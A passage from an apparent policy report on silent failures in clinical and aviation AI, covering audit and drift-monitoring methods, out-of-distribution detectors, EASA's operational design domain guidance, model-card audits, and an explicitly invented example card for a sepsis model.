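| Replay stored cases | A working copy of the model; past inputs with known outcomes | Developer or hospital; an outsider if given both | Changes since the cases were stored |
| Test on data from other sites or scanners | A working copy; outside data with known outcomes | Developer, university or group of hospitals | Sites and scanners outside the sample |
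| Run the model unseen beside current practice | Live inputs, stored outputs and later outcomes | Hospital, usually with the developer's help | Cases that the model and staff both miss; how staff respond to the output |
| Compare input statistics over time | Inputs and a baseline, but no outcomes | Hospital, or a developer that receives the inputs | Changes in what the inputs mean |
| Estimate accuracy before outcomes arrive | The model's probabilities; older cases with outcomes | Hospital or developer; an outsider with the logs | Confident errors of a new kind |

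An auditor can replay stored cases by running past inputs through the model and comparing its outputs with confirmed outcomes, such as biopsy results. The auditor must leave out any cases the developer used for training, because the model will do unusually well on them. Rerunning the same cases after each software update shows whether the update changed the model's answers. Such updates are common. *From model failure to system harm* cites an analysis in which 44.9% of FDA-authorised AI devices for radiology had received new software versions.

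Incomplete outcome data limit audits of stored scans. Patients whose scans look clear seldom have a biopsy, so a stored collection may contain very few confirmed cases of missed disease, the errors an auditor most wants to find. Experts can partly fix this by re-reading a random sample of the scans the model cleared.

*TRIAGE* (Fazilati, Rajabi and colleagues, 2026) describes failures at other sites or on other machines. External tests can catch these failures, but they need enough cases from each setting. Suppose a model misses one cancer in ten on a new type of scanner. If the test includes only ten cancers from that scanner, the model has a 35% chance of catching them all (0.9¹⁰) and appearing perfect. With 30 cancers, the chance falls to 4%. The auditor also needs to know how each image was made. *Digital infrastructures and data interoperability in radiology for prevention* (Sconfienza,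 2026) recommends storing the scanner model, the thickness of the image slices and the version of the scanning protocol, since a change in any of these could explain a drop in accuracy.

A hospital can also run a model on current patients while hiding the output from staff, as Mass General Brigham did with Epic's sepsis model. Reviewers can then examine cases where the model and the clinicians disagree. Because staff never see the output, the hospital can't learn whether they would catch the model's mistakes. Schabacker doubts that a required human check offers much protection when it may amount to a brief glance at an X-ray. He wants hospitals to test how often reviewers catch serious errors.

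### Monitoring without outcomes

The first three methods need outcome data, but hospitals can check inputs for changes straight away. FDA's *Methods and Tools for Effective Postmarket Monitoring* describes a research programme on detecting these changes and finding out why performance has shifted.

The population stability index (PSI) is a common measure. An analyst divides an input such as age into bands and compares each band's share of patients at the start, a, with its share now, b.

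PSI = sum over all bands of (b − a) × ln(b / a)

The index is 0 if nothing has changed, and many teams treat a value above 0.25 as a large shift. A hospital without access to the training data can use data from its own first months with the model as the baseline, but the index will then only reveal changes since those months. It can stay near 0 even if the hospital's patients never resembled the training data.

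An analyst can also estimate accuracy from the model's own probabilities. The model should be right about 80% of the patients it flags with an 80% chance of disease, and about 95% of those it clears with a 5% chance. The estimated accuracy is the average of these figures over all patients.

Estimating a model's accuracy from its predicted probabilities works only while those probabilities are reliable. Overconfidence on unfamiliar inputs raises the estimate, so a faulty laboratory analyser could make the model look more accurate.

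### Two changes at one hospital

Suppose a model uses a patient's age and a pattern of blood markers to detect a disease. A hospital tests 1,000 patients a month, 30% of whom are over 65. In both age groups, one in five patients has the pattern. The model estimates an 80% chance of disease for these patients and a 5% chance for everyone else, and both figures are correct. It flags the 200 patients with the pattern, of whom 160 have the disease, and clears the other 800, of whom 40 have it. It therefore classifies 160 + 760 = 920 patients correctly, an accuracy of 92%.

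The hospital then starts serving a retirement community, and the share of patients over 65 rises to 60%. The PSI for age is (0.4 − 0.7) × ln(0.4/0.7) + (0.6 − 0.3) × ln(0.6/0.3), or about 0.38, well above the 0.25 that sets off an alarm. But the markers are just as common and mean the same thing in older patients, so the model still flags 200 patients and is still right about 920, despite the drift in its inputs.

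Now suppose the ages stay as they were, but a new strain of the disease spreads that often leaves the markers normal. At the same time, a mild infection that produces the same pattern becomes common. The model still flags 200 patients, but only 100 of them have the disease, as do 100 of the 800 it clears. Accuracy falls to 80%, and the share of sick patients the model catches falls from 80% to 50%.

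The model now misses 100 sick patients a month instead of 40, but none of the monitoring would reveal this. The population stability index is 0 for both inputs, and the number of alerts is unchanged. The total number of sick patients is still 200, and the estimated accuracy is still 0.2 × 0.80 + 0.8 × 0.95 = 0.92.

The hospital could find the problem by testing a random sample of the patients the model clears. In a sample of 100, doctors would expect to find 5 with the disease before the change and 12 or 13 after it. This requires 100 extra tests a month, most of them on healthy people, but it doesn't depend on anyone suspecting an error.

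### Who should do the audit

A developer has the model, the training data and the staff to investigate a fault, but it may know little about what happened when the device was used. In one report about the glucose monitor, DarioHealth wrote that the user had refused to troubleshoot with its representatives, which left it without enough information to investigate. A developer also has a commercial interest in a good result, and it chooses which tests to run and publish.

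A hospital has the patients, their outcomes and the local equipment. But, as with sepsis alerts, it may have too few cases to reveal rare errors and may have a legal reason not to look for them. An outside auditor with data from many hospitals could compare sites and find rare errors, and would have less reason to hide them. The auditor would depend on others for nearly everything else, including a working copy of the model and permission to use patients' records.

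Even a hospital willing to share its records may not have any that would help an auditor. Sconfienza recommends that radiology departments record the name and version of each AI tool, the images it received, its output and confidence, and what the user did next. Without the version number, an auditor can't tell whether a tool gave two different answers because the patients differed or because the model had changed.

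Public databases are a poor substitute for this access. *Current challenges and the way forwards for regulatory databases of artificial intelligence* reports that searching several regulators' databases meant screening many records by hand, because the device naming system had no AI-specific codes.

The main objection to more auditing is its cost. The Paragon Institute (2025), an American think tank, warns that hospitals won't widely adopt monitoring that is too expensive or takes too much staff time. It proposes concentrating on devices whose outputs are unpredictable and whose errors could cause real harm, and leaving the rest to existing safety processes. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) warns that badly designed rules could delay useful products and discourage investment.

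Paragon's proposal is a reasonable way to spend a limited budget. Regulators can often judge a device's possible harm from its task, but its predictability is harder to judge in advance. *Benefit-Risk Reporting* found that most of the FDA's public summaries of cleared devices gave no study design, and only 6.1% reported safety risks. A device could look predictable because nobody had tested it on unusual patients. A small random check on every device, with fuller audits for the riskiest, would guard against that mistake at a modest cost.

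Most of the methods in the table require an auditor only to submit inputs and record outputs, so developers who object that an audit would expose trade secrets can keep their code and the model's internal numbers private. The auditor could also run the tests on a hospital's computers under a confidentiality agreement, if it allowed publication of the error rates. Developers have a stronger case for keeping the training data secret, since it may also contain patients' records. A summary of the ages, diseases and scanners in that data would reveal much less and still help a hospital recognise patients unlike those the developer used. Schabacker asks suppliers for something similar, which he compares to a nutrition label.

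An audit protects patients only if someone acts on its findings. Sconfienza recommends that hospitals make someone responsible for monitoring each tool and set "stop rules", conditions under which staff must stop using the tool. Schabacker wants hospitals to settle, before they install a device, who can override it, who can suspend it across a unit and who decides that it is safe to switch back on.

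## Systems built to say when they do not recognise an input

Audits find silent failures after a model has given its answers. Developers can also build in a check so that the system refuses an input it cannot handle or warns the user. Google did this in an eye-screening system that it tested in Thailand, and Europe's aviation regulator wants similar checks in aircraft and air traffic control.

### Eye screening in Thai clinics

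Diabetes can damage the retina and cause blindness if nobody catches it early. Thailand has about 4.5 million people with diabetes but only about 200 retinal specialists. Its health ministry aims to screen 60% of those with diabetes each year. Nurses at local clinics photograph patients' retinas, make a first assessment and send the photographs to an ophthalmologist, whose reply can take weeks.

Google's deep-learning system could grade a photograph within minutes. Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020) observed its use and interviewed nurses at eleven clinics for *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*. The fieldwork took place in Pathum Thani and Chiang Mai provinces, in partnership with the health ministry, according to Google's *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center*.

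The developers had set the system to reject any photograph below a quality threshold. A little blur or a dark patch could cause a rejection, even if the rest was readable. Nurses worked quickly, often in rooms they could not darken properly, and in the first months the system rejected about a fifth of their photographs. The nurses spent time retaking them, and patients whose photographs still failed had to see a specialist elsewhere on another day. For some patients this meant a long journey and lost wages. That frustrated nurses who could see no sign of disease in the rejected photograph.

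The check did stop the system from guessing, and everyone in the room knew when it had refused. But each refusal took up a nurse's time and could require a patient to travel, and the developer did not pay for either.

An earlier accuracy test could not have predicted this burden because it left out unreadable images. *Deep learning versus human graders for classifying diabetic retinopathy severity* (2019) compared the algorithm with human graders on 25,326 "gradable" images from Thailand's screening programme. That is a sensible way to compare graders, but the result applies only to patients whose images can be graded.

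A quality check also does not test for unfamiliarity. It rejects a blurred photograph of an ordinary eye, but it may pass a sharp photograph of a disease that was absent from the training data, which may then get a confident wrong grade. A later trial guarded against such errors by having regional retina specialists re-read every image. According to *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning*, the trial covered 7,651 patients between December 2018 and March 2020, and the system was 94.7% accurate at identifying sight-threatening retinopathy. The screening referred 2,412 patients (31.5%) because of disease, unreadable images or poor eyesight.

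The re-reading gave the trial a record that someone could use to discover a silent failure. It also took up the time of specialists, who are in short supply in Thailand, so a national programme could probably do it only for a sample of patients.

### What abstention costs

Abstention lowers a system's coverage, the share of cases it answers, to raise its accuracy on those cases. Suppose a model grades 1,000 photographs and gets 920 right. The developer ranks the photographs by the model's confidence and lets it abstain on the least certain ones.

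| Cases handed to a person | Coverage | Right answers | Wrong answers | Accuracy on answered cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 920 | 80 | 92% |
| 200 | 80% | 780 | 20 | 97.5% |
| 400 | 60% | 588 | 12 | 98% |

Handing the first 200 photographs to people prevents 60 wrong answers. Handing over the next 200 prevents only eight more, because the model would have graded the other 192 correctly. A developer who advertises 98% accuracy should therefore also disclose that people have to grade 40% of the photographs. Whether patients benefit depends on who those people are, how accurate they are and how long they take.

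The 12 remaining errors are the ones the model was most confident about. If they come from unfamiliar inputs, a stricter confidence threshold may never remove them, since confidence can rise as an input moves away from the training data. Language models that can decline to answer a question have the same weakness. A system needs a way to measure unfamiliarity that doesn't rely on confidence.

### How a detector works

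A detector of unfamiliar inputs scores each input by how much it differs from the training data, and issues a warning if the score passes a threshold. Lowering the threshold raises both the hit rate (the share of unfamiliar inputs that trigger a warning) and the false-alarm rate (the share of familiar inputs that do).

In the blood test described earlier, every training value lay between −3 and 3, so the score could be the distance from 0. With a threshold of 3, the detector would flag the patient whose value was 10, for whom the classifier gave a near-certain prediction.

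Inputs with several measurements can be unusual in combination even if each measurement is ordinary. The Mahalanobis distance, a common score, accounts for this. For two measurements x and y, each scaled to have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, with a correlation of r between them, the distance D is given by

D² = (x² − 2rxy + y²) / (1 − r²)

Suppose two blood markers tend to rise and fall together, with a correlation of 0.9. A patient who is 2 standard deviations above the mean on both markers has a Mahalanobis distance of about 2 from the mean. A patient who is 2 standard deviations above on one marker and 2 below on the other has a distance of about 9. Checking the range of each marker separately would not distinguish these patients.

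For images, developers usually calculate such distances from the features the model extracts, because raw pixels are a poor guide to what a picture shows. If the model has learned to ignore a difference between two kinds of image, a detector that uses those features may miss it too.

The kind of unfamiliar input also matters. The survey *Towards Open World Detection* (2025) distinguishes "far" cases, such as handwritten digits shown to a model trained on photographs of animals and vehicles, from "near" cases, which belong to new categories that resemble known ones. An eye disease that looks like diabetic retinopathy would be a near case. A developer can therefore report a high hit rate by testing on far cases, even if a hospital will mostly encounter near ones.

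### Why most warnings can be false

Suppose 100 of 10,000 inputs are unfamiliar, and a detector flags 95% of unfamiliar inputs and 5% of familiar ones. It catches 95 unfamiliar inputs and misses five, but it also raises 495 false alarms on the 9,900 familiar inputs. Staff get 590 warnings, of which only 95 (16%) are correct.

That is about six warnings for every correct one, close to the eight flagged patients per sepsis case at Michigan. If only one input in 1,000 were unfamiliar, fewer than 2% of the warnings would be correct. The rarity of sepsis likewise lowers the share of sepsis alerts that are correct.

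If 1% of inputs are unfamiliar, half the warnings would be right only if the false-alarm rate fell below 1% while the detector still caught as many unfamiliar inputs as before. Raising the threshold alone cannot achieve this, because the detector would then miss more unfamiliar inputs. The developer would need a better detector, or a quick second check that clears most false alarms before they reach a person.

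Some of the 95 correct warnings would also make no difference, because the model was about to give the right answer anyway.

### Limits on what a detector can learn

Developers have plenty of familiar data on which to measure a detector's false-alarm rate. The hit rate is harder to establish, because they can test the detector only on unfamiliar inputs they have thought of and collected.

Fang, Li and Liu (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, studied whether this difficulty can be overcome in principle. They used the theory of "probably approximately correct" learning, in which a problem is learnable if some algorithm, given enough examples, will with high probability come close to the best possible result. They found a condition that must hold for detection to be learnable, and proved that in several settings no algorithm can succeed.

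Suppose two hospitals have identical familiar patients, with blood values between −3 and 3. The unfamiliar patients have values near 2 at the first hospital and near −2 at the second, so the best detector for each hospital flags those values. An algorithm that learns only from familiar patients receives the same data at both hospitals and has no basis for choosing between the two detectors, however much of that data it receives.

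If all the unfamiliar patients had values above 3 or below −3, the algorithm could learn where the familiar range ends and would do well at both hospitals. Fang and colleagues accept that some of the conditions behind their impossibility theorems may not hold in practice.

Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, show that several of the negative results become positive under a weaker definition of learning. This definition lets the amount of data needed vary with the situation, instead of requiring one amount that is enough for every situation covered. That is encouraging for research, but a developer who does not know which situation a hospital is in still cannot promise that the detector has had enough data.

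*Level, Sharpness, and Corpus* (2026) compares current detectors across seventeen domains and finds that a detector's ranking in one domain does not carry over to others. Detectors using the Mahalanobis distance had the best average result but failed badly on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs. NegLabel, another detector, had the best worst-case result but did poorly on two other well-known image collections. The best detector differed even between closely related collections, so a hospital cannot assume that a detector ranked highly elsewhere will suit its own scans.

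Some of the tests are faulty. *Level, Sharpness, and Corpus* describes a widely used set of images, supposedly very unlike the familiar ones, that includes a copy of a picture from ImageNet's validation data. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (2026) reports a document experiment in which the "unfamiliar" category had been part of the training data. The test penalised the detector for correctly treating those documents as familiar, which was enough to reverse the result. A check of 24 standard benchmark pairs suggested that the usual method of building such tests from separate datasets does not cause this particular leak.

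Developers might instead try to predict how far a model's accuracy will fall on new data, without looking for individual unfamiliar inputs. *ODP-Bench* (2025) tested ten methods for this on 1,444 trained models and 29 datasets. They worked for some changes in the data, such as artificially corrupted images, but not reliably for the complex changes that occur in real use.

### Aviation's stated limits

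In the second issue of its concept paper on machine learning, published in March 2024, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) asks companies seeking approval to define an operational design domain for each machine-learning component. This domain is the set of conditions in which the component is meant to work. The definition guides the choice of training data and later sets the limits against which the system checks its inputs.

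Torens and Gupta (2025), of the German Aerospace Center, suggest limits on altitude, lighting, weather and location, or allowing the system to operate only between 10 am and 2 pm. An aircraft can check most of these conditions with a clock and ordinary sensors, so the check does not have to rely on another learned model.

*Runtime monitoring of operational design domain to safeguard machine learning components*, also from the German Aerospace Center, shows an aircraft abandoning a landing because people, represented by puppets, were on the landing site. A model that had learned to spot people only in midday light might report an empty site at dusk. A check on the time or light level could rule out the landing without determining whether anyone was there.

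EASA wants the system to monitor both the range and the distribution of its inputs. A range check can reject a single reading, such as an altitude above the limit. A distribution check, such as the population stability index, requires many recent inputs, so it may be too slow to help with the first unfamiliar image on a runway approach. EASA also wants the system to estimate its confidence in each output and check that the estimate stays within set limits.

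Under the guidance, users also need training and written procedures for handling these warnings, and enough notice of unsafe conditions to correct them. Where developers cannot fully explain or verify a component, EASA suggests monitoring its output and switching to a conventional backup system if necessary. Google's system had no such backup in the clinic, so patients had to go elsewhere when it refused an input.

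A system's stated limits are only as reliable as the testing done within them. In *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems*, Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026) read EASA's guidelines as requiring proof that testing covers the whole operational design domain. Ten conditions, each divided into five bands, produce nearly 9.8 million combinations. Testing each one once would be a large task, and it would still miss anything the ten conditions leave out, such as an unusual object on the runway.

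EASA describes the 2024 paper as neither definitive nor detailed guidance. The paper covers models that stay fixed after approval and systems that assist or work with people. Formal rules are still to come. In a paper for a September conference of Asian and Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) dates its first proposed specifications to 10 November 2025 and a third issue of the concept paper, also a proposal, to 3 June 2026. The third issue extends the guidance to advanced automation, in which a person may supervise remotely or not be present at all.

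Comments on the proposed specifications closed in March 2026, and EASA had not published its responses as of 10 September, according to *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026). A second proposal will apply the general requirements to particular areas of aviation.

### What a duty to warn can demand

No developer could guarantee compliance with a law that required a warning for every unfamiliar input. Developers could appear to comply by setting the warning threshold so low that the system warned about nearly everything, but this would leave operators no better informed.

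A more reasonable duty would require developers to state the limits they know about and to check for breaches of those limits that the system can measure. For less obvious cases, they could publish the detector's hit rate on named kinds of unfamiliar input, its false-alarm rate, and the expected number of warnings per day. A hospital could then work out whether it has enough staff to review the warnings. If it does not, it should narrow the tool's use or decline to install it, because it can foresee that staff will ignore many of them.

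The main objection is that warnings can shift blame to whoever receives them. After an accident, a developer whose detector gives correct warnings only 16% of the time could point to the warning and say that the operator should have stopped. But about five in six of that detector's warnings are false alarms, so it is hard to call an operator careless for dismissing them all if there was no quick way to tell which were right. The developer who chose the threshold and the deployer who accepted it would have more to explain.

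Operators bear more responsibility when they have the time, training and authority to act on warnings that are usually right. A pilot who continues an approach after a clear, reliable warning, with a working backup available, bears responsibility similar to that of a driver with epilepsy who knows the risk and drives anyway.

A pilot can make a real decision only with enough time and information to disagree with an AI system. Ryan quotes Kairós Aeroespacial, which develops one that helps flight crews compare options, as saying, "The pilot remains the decision-maker." That may describe the procedure accurately, but it does not establish that pilots have that time and information. In its conference paper, EASA warns that putting a person "in the loop" is not enough, and suggests that regulators ask whether the expected human role is realistic. It also suggests asking who remains responsible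 under advanced automation, but does not answer that question.

The 2024 guidance is clearer about the duties of organisations. The company seeking approval remains responsible for meeting EASA's objectives even if a supplier designs part of how people and the system interact. Once the system is in service, that company must also watch for drift in the inputs, while the airline or other organisation using it monitors the safety of its own operations. These duties to regulators do not determine who would have to compensate an injured passenger.

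EASA also wants systems to record their monitoring results, along with enough of their inputs, outputs and interactions with users to reconstruct an accident. On an aircraft, the recording must survive a crash. It would show whether a warning appeared and what the crew did in the seconds that followed. Official safety investigators use such evidence to prevent further accidents and do not assign blame, so a court would have to decide who was at fault. A clinic could keep a simpler log of each rejected photograph, any retakes and whether the patient reached a specialist.

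## Model cards: what they record about unfamiliar inputs and what they could add

Logs help investigators after a failure, but a hospital choosing a model needs information beforehand, including which patients the developer tested it on and how it handles other patients. The model card is the usual place for this information. Most developers write cards voluntarily, although a US rule has required similar documents for some hospital software.

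### The original proposal

Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018) proposed in *Model Cards for Model Reporting* that developers publish a one- or two-page card with each model they release. They were responding to errors in commercial systems that people noticed only after the systems were in use. Joy Buolamwini, then a graduate student at MIT, had discovered that commercial face recognition software could not detect her face.

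The proposed card has nine sections: model details, intended use, factors, metrics, evaluation data, training data, quantitative analyses, ethical considerations, and caveats and recommendations.

The developer also lists out-of-scope uses in the model card's intended use section. For example, a language model's developer might warn against using the model on texts shorter than 100 tokens (words or pieces of words). In the caveats section, the developer names any relevant groups missing from the test data.

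The factors section covers conditions that could change the model's accuracy, such as the people in a picture, the camera that took it and the lighting. Developers list the factors they think matter and the factors they tested, and explain any difference. If a factor appears only in the first list, the developer expects it to matter but has not tested it.

Mitchell and colleagues recommend evaluating models on difficult cases as well as typical ones. If a model is meant for a workplace where most people are alike, they suggest also testing it on people from outside that workplace, such as children and the elderly.

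The main example in "Model Cards for Model Reporting" is a card for a model that detects smiles in photographs. The card lists age, gender, race, skin type, camera, lens, lighting and humidity as potentially relevant, but gives results only for age and gender. When the model labelled an older man as smiling, it was wrong much more often than when it labelled people in other groups as smiling. Someone planning to use the model in a dim room could learn from the card that the developers had not measured the effect of lighting. They could not learn from it how many more errors to expect, or whether the model's confidence would fall.

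Even the results for age and gender are for familiar inputs. The training and test photographs both came from CelebA, a public collection of celebrity pictures, so the test could not measure how well the model handles pictures from other sources.

A second example covers two versions of a model that scores online comments for toxicity. The first version did badly on sentences containing words such as "gay" and "lesbian", and the fifth did much better. Mitchell and colleagues use the difference to argue that developers should update the card with every release.

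### What developers write in practice

The largest audit of model cards, *What's documented in AI?* (Liang, Rajani and colleagues, 2024), is now mainly of historical interest. It examined Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, as it stood in October 2022. Of the site's 74,970 models, 32,111 (43%) had a card, and those models accounted for 90.5% of downloads. A keyword search found a training section in 74.3% of the cards but a limitations section in only 17.4%, so about one in 13 of all models on the site had a card with a limitations section.

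The 100 most downloaded models did better, with limitations sections in 39% of their cards. But 89.2% of those sections contained disclaimers, such as a statement that the model was not intended for production. Such a disclaimer may protect the developer, but it doesn't help users identify inputs that will cause errors.

Bhat, Coursey and colleagues (2023), in *Aspirations and Practice of ML Model Documentation*, reviewed 132 documents by hand, 102 of them model cards. Only 32% described situations in which people should not use the model. More than half described the inputs the model was built for, but usually in vague terms. One card described a "Dutch pre-trained BERT model". A user can learn the language from that description, but not whether the model works on news articles, product reviews or transcribed speech.

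The card for Nvidia's PeopleNet, which finds people, bags and faces in camera images, was much more useful. It warns that the model may fail on objects smaller than 10 by 10 pixels, on objects that are more than 20% hidden or cut off, and in dim light. A buyer could check whether its own cameras produce such images before installing the model.

*Model Cards Revisited* (Puhlfürß, Butzke and Maalej, 2025) compared ten cards with 43 requirements drawn mainly from ethics guidelines and documentation frameworks. Five cards came from a group that earlier studies had praised, and five came from models that were popular on Hugging Face in early 2025. None of the ten described how the developer would keep checking the model's accuracy or which factors affect it, even though the original model card proposal has a section for those factors. Only one included contact details for its developers. Ten cards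 are too few to estimate how common these gaps are, but even the praised cards had them.

For *AI Transparency Atlas*, Mamirov, Azmain and Wang (2025) analysed 100 model cards from Hugging Face. More than 90% described the model's architecture and gave evaluation metrics, while about 60% mentioned out-of-scope uses. The cards used 947 different section names, including 97 for usage information, so a reader comparing two models' limits may have to look under different headings. The paper's scoring scheme for documentation gives out-of-scope uses 3 points out of 100 and has no separate item for results on changed data, so a developer could score well without reporting such results.

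The most recent audit covers open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, ICML, 2026) examined the 500 most downloaded on Hugging Face in January 2026. Of these, 498 (99.6%) had a model card, and 376 (75.2%) had safety-specific fields.

Chae and colleagues also measured each card's depth by counting governance-related keywords. A model's popularity explained less than 1% of the variation, while the identity of its developer predicted depth better. Among models that are already popular, more downloads do not indicate a better card. Bhat and colleagues likewise found no significant difference between the 100 most downloaded models and the next 270. These results are consistent with the finding that the top 100 cards in 2022 were fuller than average,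 because that comparison included thousands of obscure models.

### What keyword counts cannot show

The figures from these audits, 17.4% in 2022 and 75.2% in 2026, measure different things, so they don't establish a steady improvement. The first is the share of cards with a limitations section, and the second is the share of very popular models whose documentation covers safety in some form. The most common safety topics in 2026 were information security, in 288 models' cards, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, in 256. A card could cover both thoroughly without mentioning unfamiliar inputs.

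A keyword count also does not distinguish a vague warning from a measured result. One developer might write that accuracy "may vary under distribution shift", while another reports that a pedestrian detector misses 2% of people at noon and 15% at dusk. The count would include the first card and might miss the second, even though only the second would help someone decide when to use the detector. Chae and colleagues found many safety sections that warned that a model "may generate harmful content" without describing any test.

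Reading the cards by hand solves part of this problem. Bhat and colleagues could tell the PeopleNet card from the Dutch one, but their formal scores showed only whether a card covered a topic, because their raters had struggled to agree on how well it did so.

None of these audits ran the models to check whether the cards were accurate. Earlier research cited by Chae and colleagues gives some reason for doubt, since it found a significant gap between the performance developers claimed and what others measured when they used the models.

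### Whether cards change what people do

Liang and colleagues tested whether better model cards affect downloads. One of them, a Hugging Face employee, spent about 40 minutes per model writing detailed cards for 42 popular models that had little or no documentation. The team then compared these models' average weekly downloads in the three weeks before and after the new cards were added with those of 92 similar models whose cards were left unchanged.

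The researchers added the cards in two batches. Downloads of the 26 models in the first batch rose 2.2%, against 2.4% in the comparison group, though the researchers suggest that the Thanksgiving holiday may have hidden an effect. Downloads of the 16 models in the second batch rose 29%, with no significant change in the comparison group. With so few models and such different results, the experiment gives only weak evidence that cards attract users.

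Downloads are also a poor measure of whether a card prevents silent failures, because a card that clearly states a model's limits should persuade some people not to use it. If a children's hospital learns from the card that nobody tested the model on children and looks for another one, the card has worked even though it reduced downloads.

*MetaGAI* (2026) cites a 2022 study by Crisan and colleagues as evidence that interactive cards, which let readers explore a model's behaviour, helped users understand it better. Bhat and colleagues tested a tool for the data scientists who write cards, which displays the card's sections beside their code. In a laboratory study with 16 participants, those using the tool thought more carefully about how the model would be used.

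Neither finding shows that a hospital would make a different decision after reading a card. Chae and colleagues suggest comparing misuse of well-documented and poorly documented models over time, and running controlled experiments on the developers who build on them. An experiment on silent failure could give hospital staff either a standard card or one that states the model's tested limits, then ask them which of several patient groups they would use the model on.

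### Proposals that go beyond the model card

Several published proposals would fill some of the gaps. In 2018, shortly before the model card proposal, IBM researchers suggested a "FactSheet" for AI services, modelled on manufacturers' declarations that a product meets a standard. In *FactSheets*, Arnold, Bellamy and colleagues (2018) wanted suppliers to list the scenarios they had tested and how the service might respond to untested ones. According to Puhlfürß and colleagues, the proposal also asks for alerts about incompatible inputs and ways to monitor accuracy.

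Some scientific software already records the range of data a model was trained on. Dang, Heiniger-Schell and Lupascu (2026), in *PAC Studio Machine Learning*, describe a program that helps physicists interpret measurements of the electric and magnetic fields around atoms in a material. Users choose the range of each quantity in the training data, and the program writes those ranges into the model card. One frequency, for example, runs from 20 to 180 megahertz by default. Dang and colleagues tell users to treat any prediction outside the ranges as an extrapolation, and to retrain the model or validate the result independently. The ranges are exact because the program generates its own training data. Hospital records are messier, but the card for a model trained on them could still list the ages, wards and laboratory values they cover.

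A model card can also state what is unknown about a model. *PhenoBench* (2026), a benchmark for models of human health data, requires contributors to declare what data a model has been trained on, and allows "unknown" as an answer. Its cards also list what a model provably cannot represent.

System cards describe a whole product, including the software around the model. OpenAI and Anthropic publish them for their leading models, and Meta has published 22 for features of Facebook and Instagram, according to *Blueprints of Trust* (Sidhpurwala, Fox and colleagues, 2025). The wider scope matters because changes to the surrounding software can also cause silent failures. Sidhpurwala and colleagues propose adding an ongoing record of the safety flaws that the developer has fixed, each with an identification number, as the software industry does for security flaws.

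*Policy Cards* (Mavračić, 2025) proposes a file of rules that software can enforce while an AI system is running. Each rule allows an action, forbids it or sends it to a person. In an example for medical triage, the system may suggest a routine category only if the patient's vital signs have been recorded, the estimated risk is below 0.6, the model's confidence is at least 0.8 and there are no danger signs. If any vital signs are missing, a clinician must review the case. The file also specifies who reviews the system, how often, and which failures trigger a return to an earlier arrangement.

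The rule about vital signs would catch one kind of unfamiliar input, because software can easily detect missing values. The confidence rule would miss errors that the model makes with high confidence.

In a hospital, someone also has to act when a check fails. Yang, Liu and Liu (2026) propose in *A Futures Framework for Clinical AI Governance* that hospitals complete an "accountability-chain" document before a system goes into use. It would name who is responsible for developing the model, connecting it to hospital systems, testing it locally, monitoring it, training its users and reviewing incidents, and who has the authority to suspend it. It would also state where one party's responsibility passes to another. This would help fill the "responsibility vacuum" in hospital monitoring. Their paper is a viewpoint article, and they acknowledge that the framework still needs testing in practice.

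### Seven fields for silent failure

A card meant to reduce silent failures could have seven additional fields:

- the range of inputs tested
- results under named shifts, such as a new scanner or a different mix of patients
- the system's behaviour outside the tested range
- the hit rate and false-alarm rate of any warning
- the conditions for stopping use
- the named owner of monitoring
- a dated log of changes

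Most of these ideas come from published proposals. The entries on the tested range and the behaviour outside it follow FactSheets, the stopping conditions draw on policy cards, and the named owner comes from the accountability-chain document. Mitchell and colleagues call for version records, as does Mavračić.

The other parts are this report's synthesis. They are the requirement to write "not tested" beside any foreseeable shift without a result, the expected number of false warnings, a stopping rule based on patients the model did not flag, and a log of changes at the hospital as well as in the model. This report also proposes that the developer fill in the first four fields and that the hospital add local results and complete the rest.

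The entry below is for an invented sepsis model at an invented hospital, and all its figures are made up.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Range tested | 20,000 adult stays in 2025, 800 with sepsis. At a threshold of 30, the model caught 480 cases and raised 2,304 false alarms. Not tested: children, pregnant patients. |
| Results under named shifts | Emergency department: caught 325 of 500 cases. General wards: 121 of 220. Intensive care: 34 of 80. New blood analyser: 116 of 200 stored cases, against 120 with the old one. New infectious disease: not tested. |
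| Behaviour outside the range | Gives no score to patients under 18 or without a blood count, and shows the reason. Gives all other patients an ordinary score. |
| Warning | Checks for implausible laboratory values. Flagged 900 of 1,000 records with deliberate errors and 1% of ordinary records, or about four false warnings a week. Does not check for unfamiliar diseases. |
| Conditions for stopping | Each quarter, doctors review 500 randomly chosen stays without an alert. If they find 15 or more missed sepsis cases, the hospital runs a full audit. If the audit shows that the model catches under 45% of cases, the hospital suspends the alerts and nurses screen patients by hand. |
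| Owner | The chief medical informatics officer (name, telephone number) monitors the model. The medical director on call can suspend it at any hour. |
| Change log | 5 January 2026: version 2.1 goes live. 8 June: laboratory replaces its blood analyser after a rerun of 200 stored cases. 14 September: version 2.2 goes live after a rerun that caught 119 of the 200. |

The entry shows that the model gives pregnant patients an ordinary score even though nobody has tested it on them. A general disclaimer would not show this. The hospital could withhold those scores until it has test results. The entry also shows that the model catches fewer than half of the cases in intensive care, so staff there should not be reassured by a low score.

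The stopping rule is based on results from the 2025 test, in which 17,216 stays produced no alert and 320 of those patients had sepsis. A random sample of 500 such stays should therefore contain about nine missed cases. If the model caught only 30% of sepsis cases instead of 60%, with the same number of false alarms, the sample would contain about 16. Total alerts would fall by only 9%, which staff might easily attribute to a quiet month.

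A limit of 15 would trigger an unnecessary audit in about 5% of quarters. If the model's performance halved, the limit would have about a 63% chance of triggering an audit in the first quarter. A larger sample would be more reliable, but reviewing 500 records already takes doctors about 83 hours at ten minutes each. The calculation also assumes that doctors can recognise missed sepsis from the records.

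### Can anyone list the unknown?

Any list of known failures will be incomplete because nobody can write down every input a model might fail on. Recording the range of inputs the developer tested avoids some of this difficulty, since anything outside that range is untested, whether or not anyone thought of it. A hospital facing a new disease could see from the test dates that the results did not cover it.

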